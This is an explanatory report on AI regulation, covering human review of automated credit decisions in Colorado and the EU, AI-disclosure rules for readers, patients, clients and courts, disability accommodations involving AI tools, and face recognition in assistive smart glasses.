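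In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the California and Illinois laws remained in force. But the order singled out Colorado's 2024 law and added to the political pressure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's efforts among the developments behind Colorado's rewrite.

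Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court in April 2026. When the state replaced that law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit might delay the new law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. But on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the new law's compliance deadline, so a company that ignored that date would be taking a considerable risk.

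### A loan refused in Germany and in Colorado

Suppose a credit agency confuses a nurse with someone of the same name who defaulted on a debt, and gives her a poor score. A loan officer looks at the score, glances at her payslips and refuses her a loan.

In Germany, her rights under Article 22 depend on how much the officer relied on the score. If he drew strongly on it, the agency made an automated decision about her and needs a legal ground for it. Depending on the ground, she may be able to insist that a person reconsider. If the officer seriously weighed her payslips, Article 22 does not apply, though she can still require the agency to correct her file. An EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, fills much of this gap. It gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment involves automated processing,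 even if a person also took part.

From January 2027, Colorado's act would require the lender to give notice that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of refusing her, to explain the tool's role in plain language. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would not let the lender cite only "internal standards" as the reason. She could then have the false default corrected and ask for a review, but the act gives no right to correct the score itself.

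The new reviewer would have to look at the primary evidence, such as her payslips and the record of the default. But the August draft would bar the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology. Read literally, that would prevent the lender from rerunning the scoring program on her corrected file, which may be the quickest way to see how much the mistake mattered. If the lender refused to review the case, she could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the act.

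The choice between reviewing every refusal and reviewing on request affects how many people get help. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly:

- **Every refusal, in advance:** officers spend ten minutes on each case and catch 40% of the errors. They help 40 people and spend 167 hours.
- **On request:** 60 people ask, including 20 of those wrongly refused. With half an hour for each case and the applicant's own account of the facts, reviewers catch 80% of those errors. They help 16 people and spend 30 hours.

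Review on request corrects more than twice as many errors per hour, but it leaves 84 people wrongly refused instead of 60, and most of those 84 never asked for a review.

### What a reviewer can and cannot check

Like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, a loan officer can look up a mistaken fact but cannot tell from one file whether the program weights the facts badly. Checking the weights takes the repayment records of thousands of borrowers. So even for an officer with 20 years of experience, the score is a cognitive prosthesis for predicting repayment, though it is only a decision aid for the facts. The ICO acknowledges in its draft that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to fully explain or challenge.

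A law that requires a competent reviewer therefore protects people fairly well from factual errors but poorly from a bad formula. To detect a bad formula, the lender has to test it on its past loans.

For errors that a reviewer can catch, regulators could ask for better evidence of review than a signature, such as results from tests with planted errors. If officers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to tell a working review from a formality. Officers could also record a provisional view before seeing the score. This would help show whether they had drawn strongly on the score, which is the question under the SCHUFA ruling, and would give a Colorado lender the evidence it needs to rebut the presumption.

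### Do review duties do more good than harm?

Even if reviewers are not very accurate, one argument for requiring human review is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. If a nurse's file lists a loan she never took out, she can tell a reviewer who has the power to reverse the decision. An automated appeal might handle a simple mix-up just as well, but probably not a problem its designers didn't anticipate.

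Another reason to require human review is dignity. Many people find it degrading for a machine to make an important decision about them based on how others with similar records behaved. They want someone to listen and give reasons. This is a good argument for letting applicants talk to someone who has read their file, but it doesn't justify merely having a person sign a form the applicant never sees. An applicant who expects a loan officer to be prejudiced may also prefer to have the program decide.

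Review can also deter companies from using bad systems, because it makes errors expensive. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 10,000 people a year and each review costs $50. If 20% of them ask for a review, the lender pays $100,000 a year and has a reason to improve its system. If only 0.2% ask, about the share of patients said to appeal UnitedHealth's denials, the lender pays $1,000, which it can ignore.

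Green's criticism that review duties legitimize poor systems applies most strongly to laws that exempt a decision because a person took part, as the GDPR, the British rules and California's privacy rules do. It applies less to Colorado's act because, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, the act has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a human reviews.

But Colorado's rewrite of its 2024 law also dropped the requirement for impact assessments, which might have revealed a bad formula before anyone used it. A Colorado lender could now give a careful human review to every applicant who asks for one and still use a score it has never tested.

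## Rules on disclosing the use of AI

Lawmakers who doubt that reviewers catch enough errors can also require that AI use be disclosed to the people it affects. People who know that AI was involved can ask questions, refuse the work or examine it more closely. The table sorts the main rules by who receives the disclosure and why.

| Who is told | Main reason | Rule | After a human review |
|---|---|---|---|
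| Readers | Authorship | EU AI Act, Article 50, on published text | No notice, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| Patients | Consent | California AB 3030, on AI-written messages | No notice |
| Patients | Consent | Texas SB 1188, on AI in diagnosis | Notice still due |
| Clients | Informed choice and fees | American Bar Association, Formal Opinion 512 | Notice still due in some cases |
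| Courts | Reliability | Local rule in the Northern District of Texas | Notice still due |
| Courts | Reliability | Illinois Supreme Court policy | No notice |

Three of the six rules are based on the assumption that a text someone has properly reviewed is as good as one they wrote themselves. That is often true, but only if they actually reviewed it and the disclosure notice was meant only to ensure accuracy.

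### Readers and the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that make AI systems must ensure that chatbot users are told they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

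The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the article but do not bind the courts. An AI-generated summary of a newspaper story about a town council's decision needs a label, but a fantasy novel does not. A consultant's advice to a client doesn't need one either, because private correspondence is not published. Purely personal use is also exempt. The landlady's use counts as professional because she earns regular income from her guests, but an ordinary description of her room would not be a matter of public interest.

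The first important exception covers tools that assist with standard editing. Their makers don't have to mark output as AI-generated if it tidies existing content without changing its meaning, style or intent. Grammar correction, minor polishing and translation qualify. Boxes and heatmaps on medical images do too, so the radiologist's software need not mark its outlines. Summaries don't qualify, nor do paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning.

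The European Commission applies the same exception to assistive technology that lets disabled people communicate, such as a customised synthetic voice, as long as it only transforms what the person has put in. The exception plainly covers a voice that reads out a typed sentence. It is less clear whether it covers a program that turns three typed words into a paragraph, since the program has to supply some of the meaning. Someone who needs a minute to type each word may depend on such a program.

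### Where publishers draw the line

Publishers make a similar distinction between assistive and generative use. Sage asks authors to disclose tools that produce content, but not tools that suggest improvements to text they wrote themselves. Springer Nature exempts AI copy editing for readability, style and grammar from disclosure, as long as a human remains accountable for the final version. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to describe their use of AI when they submit a paper. It does not accept chatbots as authors, because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

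Amazon's self-publishing service requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, even if they edited it substantially. Amazon counts AI translation as generated content, while the EU's guidelines count it as standard editing. So a novelist who translates her own book with AI must disclose this to Amazon, but under the AI Act the translation program does not have to mark the text as AI-generated.

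Under these policies, disclosure mostly depends on how the text was produced, not on whether anyone reviewed it. Exempting reviewed text would make little sense here, because nearly every author reads a manuscript before submitting it and could claim the exemption.

### Published text that a person has reviewed

Under the second exception in Article 50, a publisher may leave the label off a text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

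The guidelines set a fairly high standard for both conditions. The reviewer must examine the substance of the text, know the subject and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, a written editorial policy, a review by another AI system or an editor's cursory approval is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

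Under this exception, readers don't learn that AI wrote the article, but they can find out who is responsible for it. That may be better for accountability than an AI-disclosure label, which doesn't identify that person.

It also makes qualifying for the exception expensive. Suppose a news site publishes 200 AI-generated articles a day and needs 20 minutes to check the facts in each. The checks would take about 67 hours of staff time a day, while a label would cost almost nothing. A site that didn't want to pay for the checks would have good reason to label its articles, or to do neither and hope that nobody noticed. Readers can't tell a properly reviewed article from an unreviewed one published illegally, because neither has a label.

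Regulators have a better chance of finding out, because they can ask publishers about their labelling practices. Publishers can also show compliance by following a code of practice. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by the time enforcement began, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

### Patients in California and Texas

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to generate messages to patients about their health. A letter or email must begin with a prominent notice that AI generated it. The notice must stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and must come at the start and end of a phone message. The message must also explain how to reach a human. The law does not cover appointment reminders or bills.

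None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The act doesn't define a review, set a minimum time for one or require a record of it. It also doesn't require the provider to know the subject or the patient, so under a literal reading, a dental hygienist could approve a letter about a lung scan.

An earlier draft, from June, may have been better. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) of that draft refers to a label for messages generated by AI and "reviewed by a human", so the draft appears to have kept a notice even after review. The notice would have told patients that AI generated the message and that a person reviewed it, though they would still have had to trust the clinic to report the review truthfully.

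Texas treats review and disclosure as separate duties. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, a practitioner may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record. The practitioner must review every record the AI creates, following the Texas Medical Board's standards, and also disclose the use of AI to patients. A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 and a knowing one up to $25,000. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the law does not specify how to make the disclosure.

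A second Texas law, HB 149, has applied since January 2026 and appears in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). A provider that uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" must give the patient a plain-language notice no later than the first day of care, except in an emergency. The law makes no exception for human review, and a hyperlink to a web page is enough. Its scope is uncertain because the notice has to state that the person is interacting with an AI system, which describes a chatbot much better than software that a doctor consults in another room. The attorney general enforces the law, and a provider has 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit. If a court finds a violation, the agency that licensed the provider can add its own penalties, including loss of the licence, but only if the attorney general recommends it.

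### A letter approved in eight seconds

Suppose a clinic's AI system drafts a 250-word letter to a patient after a blood test, telling her that her potassium is normal and that she should keep taking her tablets. But the AI has used last year's result, and this year's is dangerously high. A doctor opens the draft and approves it eight seconds later. Reading it would have taken about a minute, and checking the result against the patient's record a little longer.

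In California, the letter should have carried the notice, because nobody can read 250 words in eight seconds. But the doctor's click makes the letter look exempt, so the clinic sends it without the notice. If nobody had reviewed the draft, a clinic that obeyed the law would have included the notice. The clinic's software may have recorded when the doctor opened and approved the draft. Those records would be good evidence against the clinic, but the patient has no reason to ask for them because she doesn't know that AI wrote the letter.

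In Texas, the doctor's duties depend on what the AI did. If it read the patient's record and recommended that she stay on the tablets, SB 1188 required the doctor to disclose the use of AI and to review the draft properly. The doctor almost certainly did not review it properly, but a sentence on the form the patient signed when she joined the clinic might satisfy the disclosure requirement. If the doctor had decided on the treatment and the AI only put the decision into words, SB 1188 probably does not apply, and the clinic would have to work out whether HB 149 does.

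So the Californian patient gets no warning, and the Texan may have had a general one months earlier. Neither learns the most important fact, that the doctor did not read the letter. Texas law at least makes the careless review itself a violation, whatever the clinic told the patient.

### Clients and fees

The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of American lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers, but it shows how lawyers' existing duty to communicate with clients can apply to their use of AI without a new statute.

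Under the opinion, lawyers don't have to mention every use of AI, but they must answer truthfully if a client asks. They must also raise the subject themselves if the AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as when a predicted result will inform whether to settle. Before a lawyer enters a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, the client must give informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

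Fees are another reason to tell the client about the use of AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent instructing the AI and checking its draft, but not for the time it saved. Suppose a contract would take four hours to draft unaided, at $300 an hour, and AI reduces this to 15 minutes of instructions and an hour of checking. The bill should fall from $1,200 to $375. The client has an interest in knowing how long the work took, however well the lawyer checked the contract.

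### Courts

American courts became interested in disclosure in 2023, when lawyers began filing briefs that cited judgments a chatbot had invented. The federal courts still had no common rule in 2026. The Northern District of Texas requires lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose that on the first page, and treats the absence of a disclosure as certification that nobody used it. The neighbouring Eastern District reminds lawyers that they must verify anything a computer writes for them. The federal appeals court that covers both districts considered requiring a certificate about AI and in 2024 decided against it.

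By contrast, the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in effect since January 2025, authorises the use of AI and states that courts should not require lawyers to disclose it in a pleading. The lawyer remains responsible for the content. The argument against requiring disclosure is that lawyers already vouch for a filing by signing it, and an invented judgment is equally bad whether it came from a chatbot or a careless trainee. Lawyers who file one can face sanctions with or without a disclosure rule.

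The lawyer with the two invented judgments would have broken the duty to verify in any of these courts. In the Northern District he would also have had to tell the judge that he had used AI, and a clerk might then have checked his citations first. But opponents usually check them anyway, so courts need the warning less than any other audience. Ontario's rule is more direct. Since December 2024, anyone who signs a written argument there has had to certify that they are satisfied every authority in it is authentic. The certificate covers the check that matters, and the rule applies whether or not the lawyer uses AI.

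The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has stricter rules on AI for witness evidence than for written legal arguments. It bans the use of generative AI to produce the content of witness statements, which must state that AI was not used in this way. It permits AI in written arguments but requires the author to verify the citations. A lawyer can check that a cited judgment exists, but reviewing a chatbot's wording cannot make it the witness's own memory.

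### When review is no substitute for disclosure

The New South Wales rule reflects a limit of human review that the exceptions for reviewed text do not account for. Review can make a text more accurate, but it cannot replace consent, lower a bill or make the reviewer the author. A patient who objects to software processing her medical history has the same objection even if a doctor checks the resulting letter.

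Even where disclosure is meant only to protect accuracy, a reviewer may be unable to judge the text. A cardiologist can read every word of an AI-written letter about a rare skin disease and still not know whether the advice is right. The cardiologist's patient therefore has more reason to want a warning than the patient of a dermatologist who used the same program. The letter would meet California's test, but probably not the EU's standard for published text, which requires the reviewer to have relevant knowledge.

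Even experts can miss what an AI summary leaves out. Suppose AI condenses a 40-page medical file into one page and omits an allergy. Every sentence on the page is true, so a doctor who checks each one will find nothing wrong. To notice the missing allergy, she would have to read the full file, which the summary was meant to save her from doing. A clinic that drops the AI disclosure notice because a doctor has reviewed the summary therefore still leaves the patient at risk.

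### The case for wide disclosure

The best argument for telling people more often that AI was used is that they sometimes know things the reviewer does not. A patient who reads in a letter that she has never smoked, when she smoked for 20 years, can correct the mistake with a phone call. She is more likely to read the letter carefully if she knows a program assembled it.

Disclosure also helps after something has gone wrong, because injured people can hardly investigate a tool they don't know was used. A notice on each denial would have given the patients who sued Cigna a starting point for proving that its program had handled their claims. The benefit is modest, since a notice doesn't prove that the AI caused the error.

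A notice requirement can also improve human review if the exemption for reviewed letters is hard to earn. A clinic that dislikes opening its letters with an AI warning could avoid the warning by having doctors read the letters properly. California's act creates this incentive in theory, but in practice a clinic gets much the same benefit if a doctor clicks to approve a letter without reading it properly.

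### The case against it

People ignore notices they see everywhere. Since most American physicians now use AI in some way, a patient would learn nothing about her own letter from a general statement that her clinic uses it. Texas accepts a hyperlink, which makes this worse because few patients will open it. Under the EU's guidelines, a notice does not count if people can easily miss it, for example because it is hidden in a menu or terms of use.

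Notices are also a weak way to catch errors even when people read them. Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 AI-written letters a year, 100 of them with a serious mistake:

- **Notice only:** 5% of patients phone to check, at five minutes a call. The clinic spends 42 hours and finds about five of the mistakes.
- **Real review:** a doctor spends one minute on each letter and catches 60% of the mistakes. The clinic spends 167 hours and finds 60.

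Reviewing the letters finds about three times as many mistakes per hour as notices do. The comparison slightly understates the value of notices, because patients whose letters contain something odd are more likely to phone. But it suggests that a clinic with limited time should spend it reading the letters.

The lack of a clear threshold for disclosure is harder to fix. A program can correct a comma, smooth a sentence, reorganise a paragraph or write the whole page, and people often move between these uses within an hour. The EU's guidelines exempt "minor stylistic polishing" but not changes that affect style, so two careful lawyers could disagree about the same paragraph. A strict threshold would require labels on nearly everything, but loosening it would let people describe generated text as merely edited.

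The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose two employees each write a weekly report. One has dyslexia and dictates her findings to an AI system that turns them into clean prose, while the other types his own. If their employer requires a notice for generated text, she has to attach it to every report and he never does, even if her findings are better. If readers mark down work that carries an AI label, as some experiments have found, they will mark down every report she writes. The notice may also lead colleagues to guess at a disability she would rather keep private.

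A rule like Ontario's would treat these two employees alike, because both would certify that they had checked their facts and neither would have to name a tool. The employee who cannot vouch for her spelling could still comply, because she knows her own findings. The rule would not help a patient who objects to AI processing her records, so obtaining consent requires a separate notice before the clinic uses the tool.

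## Disabled users: accommodations and exemptions

Most rules that restrict AI or require a label on it are written for people who could do the work without it. Such a rule can shut a disabled person out of the work. Disability law may then require an employer, university or court to make a change, known as a reasonable accommodation in the United States and a reasonable adjustment in the United Kingdom.

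### What the law requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 protects employees who can perform the essential functions of a job, with or without an accommodation. Employers must provide a needed accommodation unless it would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. Common accommodations include new equipment, part-time schedules and changes to exams or training materials (Koya, 2026). The employer doesn't have to drop an essential function or accept work below the standard it sets for everyone else. To decide which functions are essential, courts consider the employer's judgment, the job description, how much time the task takes and what happens if nobody does it.

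Public bodies and businesses that serve the public can similarly refuse a change that would fundamentally alter what they offer. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2001 to Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a leg condition that made it painful and dangerous to walk a course. The PGA Tour argued that walking was part of the competition, but the Court held that golf is essentially about making shots and let Martin ride in a cart. So an organisation can't settle the matter just by declaring that unaided writing is part of the task.

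In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires an employer to take and pay for reasonable steps to remove a disadvantage that its practices, or the lack of an aid, cause a disabled person, if the disadvantage is more than minor. The Act has no list of essential functions, but the word "reasonable" limits the employer's duty much as such a list would. The law firm Irwin Mitchell gives the example of Haynes, an experienced policeman who wanted promotion without an interview. Dropping the interview was not a reasonable adjustment.

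Under British law, a university need not lower an exam's competence standard for a disabled student, but it may have to change how it tests that standard. Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at Bristol with severe social anxiety, had to explain her laboratory work in oral interviews. The High Court held in 2024 that the university should have adjusted the interviews, because speaking aloud was a way of assessing her physics, not the competence being assessed.

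### A dyslexic professional who drafts with AI

Suppose a social worker with dyslexia visits families, dictates what she found, and has an AI system turn it into a report. Her employer then bans generative AI. Her job is to judge whether a child is safe and to tell others clearly, and she can do both with the tool. Typing the report unaided is probably not essential to the job. A copy editor with dyslexia would have a much weaker case for an exemption, because finding spelling mistakes is the job.

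The employer's best objection is confidentiality, since the reports name children, but this justifies requiring a secure tool rather than refusing all help. Under the ADA, an employer may choose between accommodations that work, so it could offer dictation software and a proofreader instead of the AI tool. If the AI licence costs $30 a month and the proofreader works two hours a week at $25 an hour, the proofreader costs about seven times as much. Neither sum would be an undue hardship for a public agency.

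No published decision seems to settle whether an employer must allow a dyslexic professional to draft with AI. Employees have won some cases about older kinds of help and lost others. Herrington Carmichael's *Dyslexic chef wins employment tribunal* describes an employer that ended a chef's contract after an assessment had suggested a wireless headset. The employer conceded that it had failed to make reasonable adjustments. In Employment Tribunals' *Miss A Roberts v West London NHS Trust*, a tribunal rejected all the claims of a dyslexic health worker who had done her job for many years. An employer may not have to provide an aid even if it has been recommended. Irwin Mitchell's *Auxiliary aids and reasonable adjustments* (2026) describes a case involving Ofsted, the school and childcare inspectorate, and an employee returning from cancer treatment. A tribunal called the recommended aids "desirable"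 but found no breach in Ofsted's failure to provide them, and the employee appealed to the Employment Appeal Tribunal.

If the social worker gets the tool, she is still accountable for her findings. If the AI changed "no bruises" to "bruises", she would notice when she heard the draft read aloud, so the accommodation doesn't excuse sending a draft she never listened to. The employer should bear the risk of misspellings, since it can have someone else proofread or decide that an occasional one doesn't matter.

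### A student who asks for AI in an exam

American regulations require an exam to measure what it is meant to measure rather than the effects of a disability, unless it is meant to test the impaired skill. In 2011 a federal appeals court applied this rule to the case of Stephanie Enyart, a nearly blind law graduate who wanted to take the bar exam on a laptop with software that magnified the text and read it aloud. The testing body had offered large print and a human reader. The court upheld an order for the software because the exam tested law, and reading print was only a way to access the questions.

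An AI system can do several things in an exam, and they call for different answers.

| What the AI does | History exam | Exam in written English |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the questions aloud | Usually reasonable | Reasonable unless the exam tests reading |
| Types what the student dictates | Usually reasonable | Reasonable unless the exam tests spelling or punctuation |
| Turns rough notes into paragraphs | Doubtful if organising an argument earns marks | Defeats the purpose |
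| Supplies facts or arguments | Defeats the purpose | Usually defeats the purpose |

A general-purpose chatbot does all four, so a student who asks just for "AI" will probably lose, but one who asks for a program restricted to the first two has a good case.

Disability advocates in Australia have pressed universities to accept AI as an adjustment, but courts do not yet appear to have ruled on such a request from an exam candidate. The closest rulings concern other adjustments. LCW's *Court Rejects Student’s Accommodation Request to Reshape Doctoral Program Requirements* (2026) describes a court's refusal to make Vanderbilt redesign its doctorate for a student who fell ill after years of good results. In 2025, the US Supreme Court helped students by holding that disability claims about education face the same standards as any other disability claim (Education Week, 2025). Some lower courts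 had required proof that the school acted in bad faith or with gross misjudgment.

A Tennessee case shows that accommodations can fail a disabled student even when everyone agrees to them. William A. graduated from high school with good grades although he could not read. To write a paper, he dictated a topic, had ChatGPT write the text, and ran it through Grammarly, a program that corrects prose. In February 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling in his favour, which Oettinger (2025), in *Court Sets Precedent*, summarises as finding that accommodations are no substitute for remediation. He had sued under special-education law, which obliges a school to teach. An employer may only need a report to get written, but a school that gives a student a prosthesis for reading and stops teaching him to read has failed at its job.

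Suspicion of AI use also causes trouble for disabled students who don't use it. El-Yaouti (2026), in *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability*, reports a disability lawsuit by a student who says that she obeyed a ban on AI, but that staff mistook writing traits linked to her disabilities for signs of AI-generated text.

### A litigant without a lawyer

A person with a brain injury who sues a landlord without a lawyer may need help to organise the facts, understand a motion and meet a deadline. The ADA covers state courts, and *Advancing Court Accessibility for Individuals with Disabilities* (Ballinger, 2025) sets out their duties for judges and staff. The ADA doesn't cover federal courts, as a federal judge in Missouri told a man who wanted 50% more time for every deadline because of post-traumatic stress (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Time-and-a-Half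 Accommodation for Allegedly Disabled Pro Se Litigant*). In Arizona, another federal judge declined a request to handle all pretrial matters in writing, or by telephone or with the camera off (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Declines Pro Se Litigant's Request for Certain Disability Accommodations*, 2026). Federal judges can still adjust their procedures, but litigants can't use the ADA to require this.

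In 2026, a defendant before the Vermont Superior Court asked for extra time and for the court's help preparing her filings. A judge who helps one side write its case can hardly stay neutral. An AI system could give much of the same help without involving the judge, which seems a good reason to allow its use.

Most courts don't ban generative AI, so disabled litigants don't need an accommodation to use it. But the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* reports that some courts have banned it for both lawyers and unrepresented people. A disabled litigant in one of those courts would need an exception, and no court seems to have published a decision on such a request. The closest ruling is in Morgan v. V2X, an employment discrimination case in Colorado. On 30 March 2026, a magistrate judge decided how far work-product protection, which keeps a party's case preparation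 private, covers someone who prepares with AI. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Work Product Privilege and AI* (2026) describes the questions in the case. Mealey's *Court* (2026) reports that unrepresented people get the same protection as lawyers but must keep confidential material out of consumer AI models. A court could attach the same condition to a disability accommodation.

Invented judgments are the bigger difficulty. A lawyer can look up a citation, but this litigant may not understand what comes up. A court could ask every unrepresented person to attach a copy of each judgment cited. Getting the copy shows that the judgment exists, and a law librarian can help the person find it. It is harder to tell whether the judgment supports the argument, but courts also face that problem with unrepresented people who write their own papers.

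### Describing a face and naming it

In all three requests, the person who benefits from the AI also takes most of the risk. But when a blind person wants to know who is in the room, the answer also affects the interests of the other people there.

Be My Eyes, a Danish app launched in 2015, connects blind people by video with sighted volunteers. In 2023 it added an AI tool that describes images, now called Be My AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Early users could ask it what people looked like. The New York Times reported that July that the app had begun to obscure faces for privacy reasons, which dismayed some blind users. They wanted information that sighted people get by glancing around. OpenAI later said it was working on ways to describe people without naming them.

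That distinction matters under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act. A company needs a person's written consent before it collects a scan of their face geometry, the measurements that tell one face from another. The person can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly. There is no exception for assistive technology. Describing someone as "a smiling woman with grey hair" may not require a scan, but naming her from her face does, because the software has to compare her with stored faces. If a blind man in Chicago passes 30 people a day and his glasses identify each of them without consent, the company could face $30,000 in claims for a single day, although a human volunteer could lawfully recognise the same people.

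Face recognition apps for blind users would reduce the privacy problem by naming only people who agree to be identified. Microsoft's Seeing AI app has long let users photograph a friend and hear the friend's name the next time the app recognizes them. The app must still scan other people's faces to check whether they match the friend's. In 2024, a federal appeals court in California held that Illinois's biometric privacy law didn't cover temporary face data Facebook had created from a non-user's photograph, because the data could not identify him. The ruling supports this kind of design, but it doesn't bind Illinois courts.

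A small list of friends also makes mistakes rarer. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons. With 50 friends on the list, a stranger has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being identified as one of them. If the software compared each face with a million social media accounts instead, it would match about ten wrong people each time. A sighted user could notice the mistake by looking at the profile picture, but a blind user would have to wait until the person spoke.

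### The 2026 argument over smart glasses

Blind people have good reasons to like camera glasses. Aaron Preece, the blind editor of a magazine published by the American Foundation for the Blind, told Philstar (2026) that users have to point a phone in the right direction, while a camera on the head is "a lot more intuitive". Meta's glasses also let users reach a Be My Eyes volunteer.

The dispute in 2026 was mostly over Name Tag, a planned feature of Meta's smart glasses that would identify people and give the wearer information about them. According to an internal document, Meta planned to release it first at a conference for the blind (Biometric Update, *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*). In June, WIRED found unreleased code for the feature in an app that millions of people had downloaded (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along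 than you realize*). Meta removed the code within days, the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *VICTORY*). But in July, Meta's technology chief said in an interview that the company was exploring uses for face recognition, including as a tool for visually impaired people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*).

Opponents organised early. The ACLU of Massachusetts published a letter from 75 groups, including advocates for survivors of domestic violence, who fear that the glasses would let anyone identify a stranger. The Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network signed another letter, from the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and others. Ariana Aboulafia, who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, accuses Meta of using accessibility as a Trojan horse. In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*,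 Aboulafia (2026) points out that blind passers-by can't see the light that shows the glasses are recording, and that disabled people are more likely than others to be stalked. Aboulafia also quotes the AFB's description of the glasses as "an accessibility tool only by coincidence".

Other groups have worked with Meta or defended the people who wear its glasses. The American Council of the Blind partnered with the company to give glasses to blind veterans in July. In Britain, the Royal National Institute of Blind People and Guide Dogs warned in October that bans by venues could exclude blind customers, according to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026). These groups were supporting glasses that describe and read, which doesn't amount to endorsing Name Tag. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed 16 resolutions that summer, and none of their titles mentions face recognition.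 Several concern products that blind people can't use properly, including Facebook and recruitment software.

Equality with sighted people is a stronger reason to let AI name a blind user's friends than to let it name strangers, because sighted people recognise their friends but can't name a stranger. Requiring consent would still put blind people at a disadvantage, since a sighted person also recognises 200 slight acquaintances without asking any of them. Many blind people would find it tiresome or embarrassing to ask each one, but that burden seems smaller than the danger that naming people without consent would pose to someone hiding from a violent former partner.

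### How blind users check descriptions

Blind people rarely accept a description without checking it. A11y Paradise's *Misfitting With AI* summarises interviews that Alharbi and colleagues held with 26 blind people. Errors were common with complicated page layouts, languages other than English and objects from cultures the software handled badly. Interviewees tested an app on familiar things, felt or smelled the object, compared answers from several devices, and asked sighted people when it seemed worth it. The landlady can make similar checks with her cane, her test glass and her neighbour.

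Long answers make checking harder. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reports a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gives lengthy answers instead of the particular detail a user needs. If each statement in a description has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a description with 12 statements has about a 22% chance of at least one error. A user who only wanted to know whether the milk was out of date would be better off with one statement, which would have a 2% chance of being wrong.

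Asking a sighted person for help also has drawbacks. For *The AI Quagmire* (2026), the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,070 American AI users with disabilities and 665 without. Those with disabilities described problems in high-stakes settings such as employment and health care. The foundation also found a clear preference for human help when privacy was at stake. A blind person may trust a chosen friend with a medical letter more than a company that might store it.

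Experiments can measure how often people catch errors better than interviews can, because interviewees can describe only the errors they discovered. In 2017 MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues studied how blind people understood automatic captions on social media pictures, including captions that didn't fit the accompanying message. Participants tended to trust the caption and imagine details that would explain the mismatch. Wording that stressed the chance of error made them more likely to suspect the caption. Captioning systems have improved greatly since then and make fewer errors, but people probably have even less reason to suspect a description that is fluent and usually accurate.

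### Whose words are they?

When AI supplies part of a person's writing, someone may question whether that person is the author. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects human expression, and that using AI as a tool to assist a human author doesn't remove that protection. It also concluded that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors.

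The U.S. Copyright Office's examples of disabled creators include the country singer Randy Travis, who lost most of his speech after a stroke. His 2024 song used an AI model of his voice to reshape another singer's performance. By the same reasoning, a dyslexic novelist who dictates a chapter and has AI correct it remains its author. Someone who asks for "a sad story about a lighthouse" is not the author of the result, even if a disability prevents them from writing one. The EU AI Act's exception for standard editing draws a similar line.

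A person can be accountable for a text without being its author in the legal sense. An AI-written article may have no copyright owner, but the person who publishes it can still be sued for defamation if it contains a lie. The Copyright Office's test also depends on knowing what the person contributed, which can be hard to establish.

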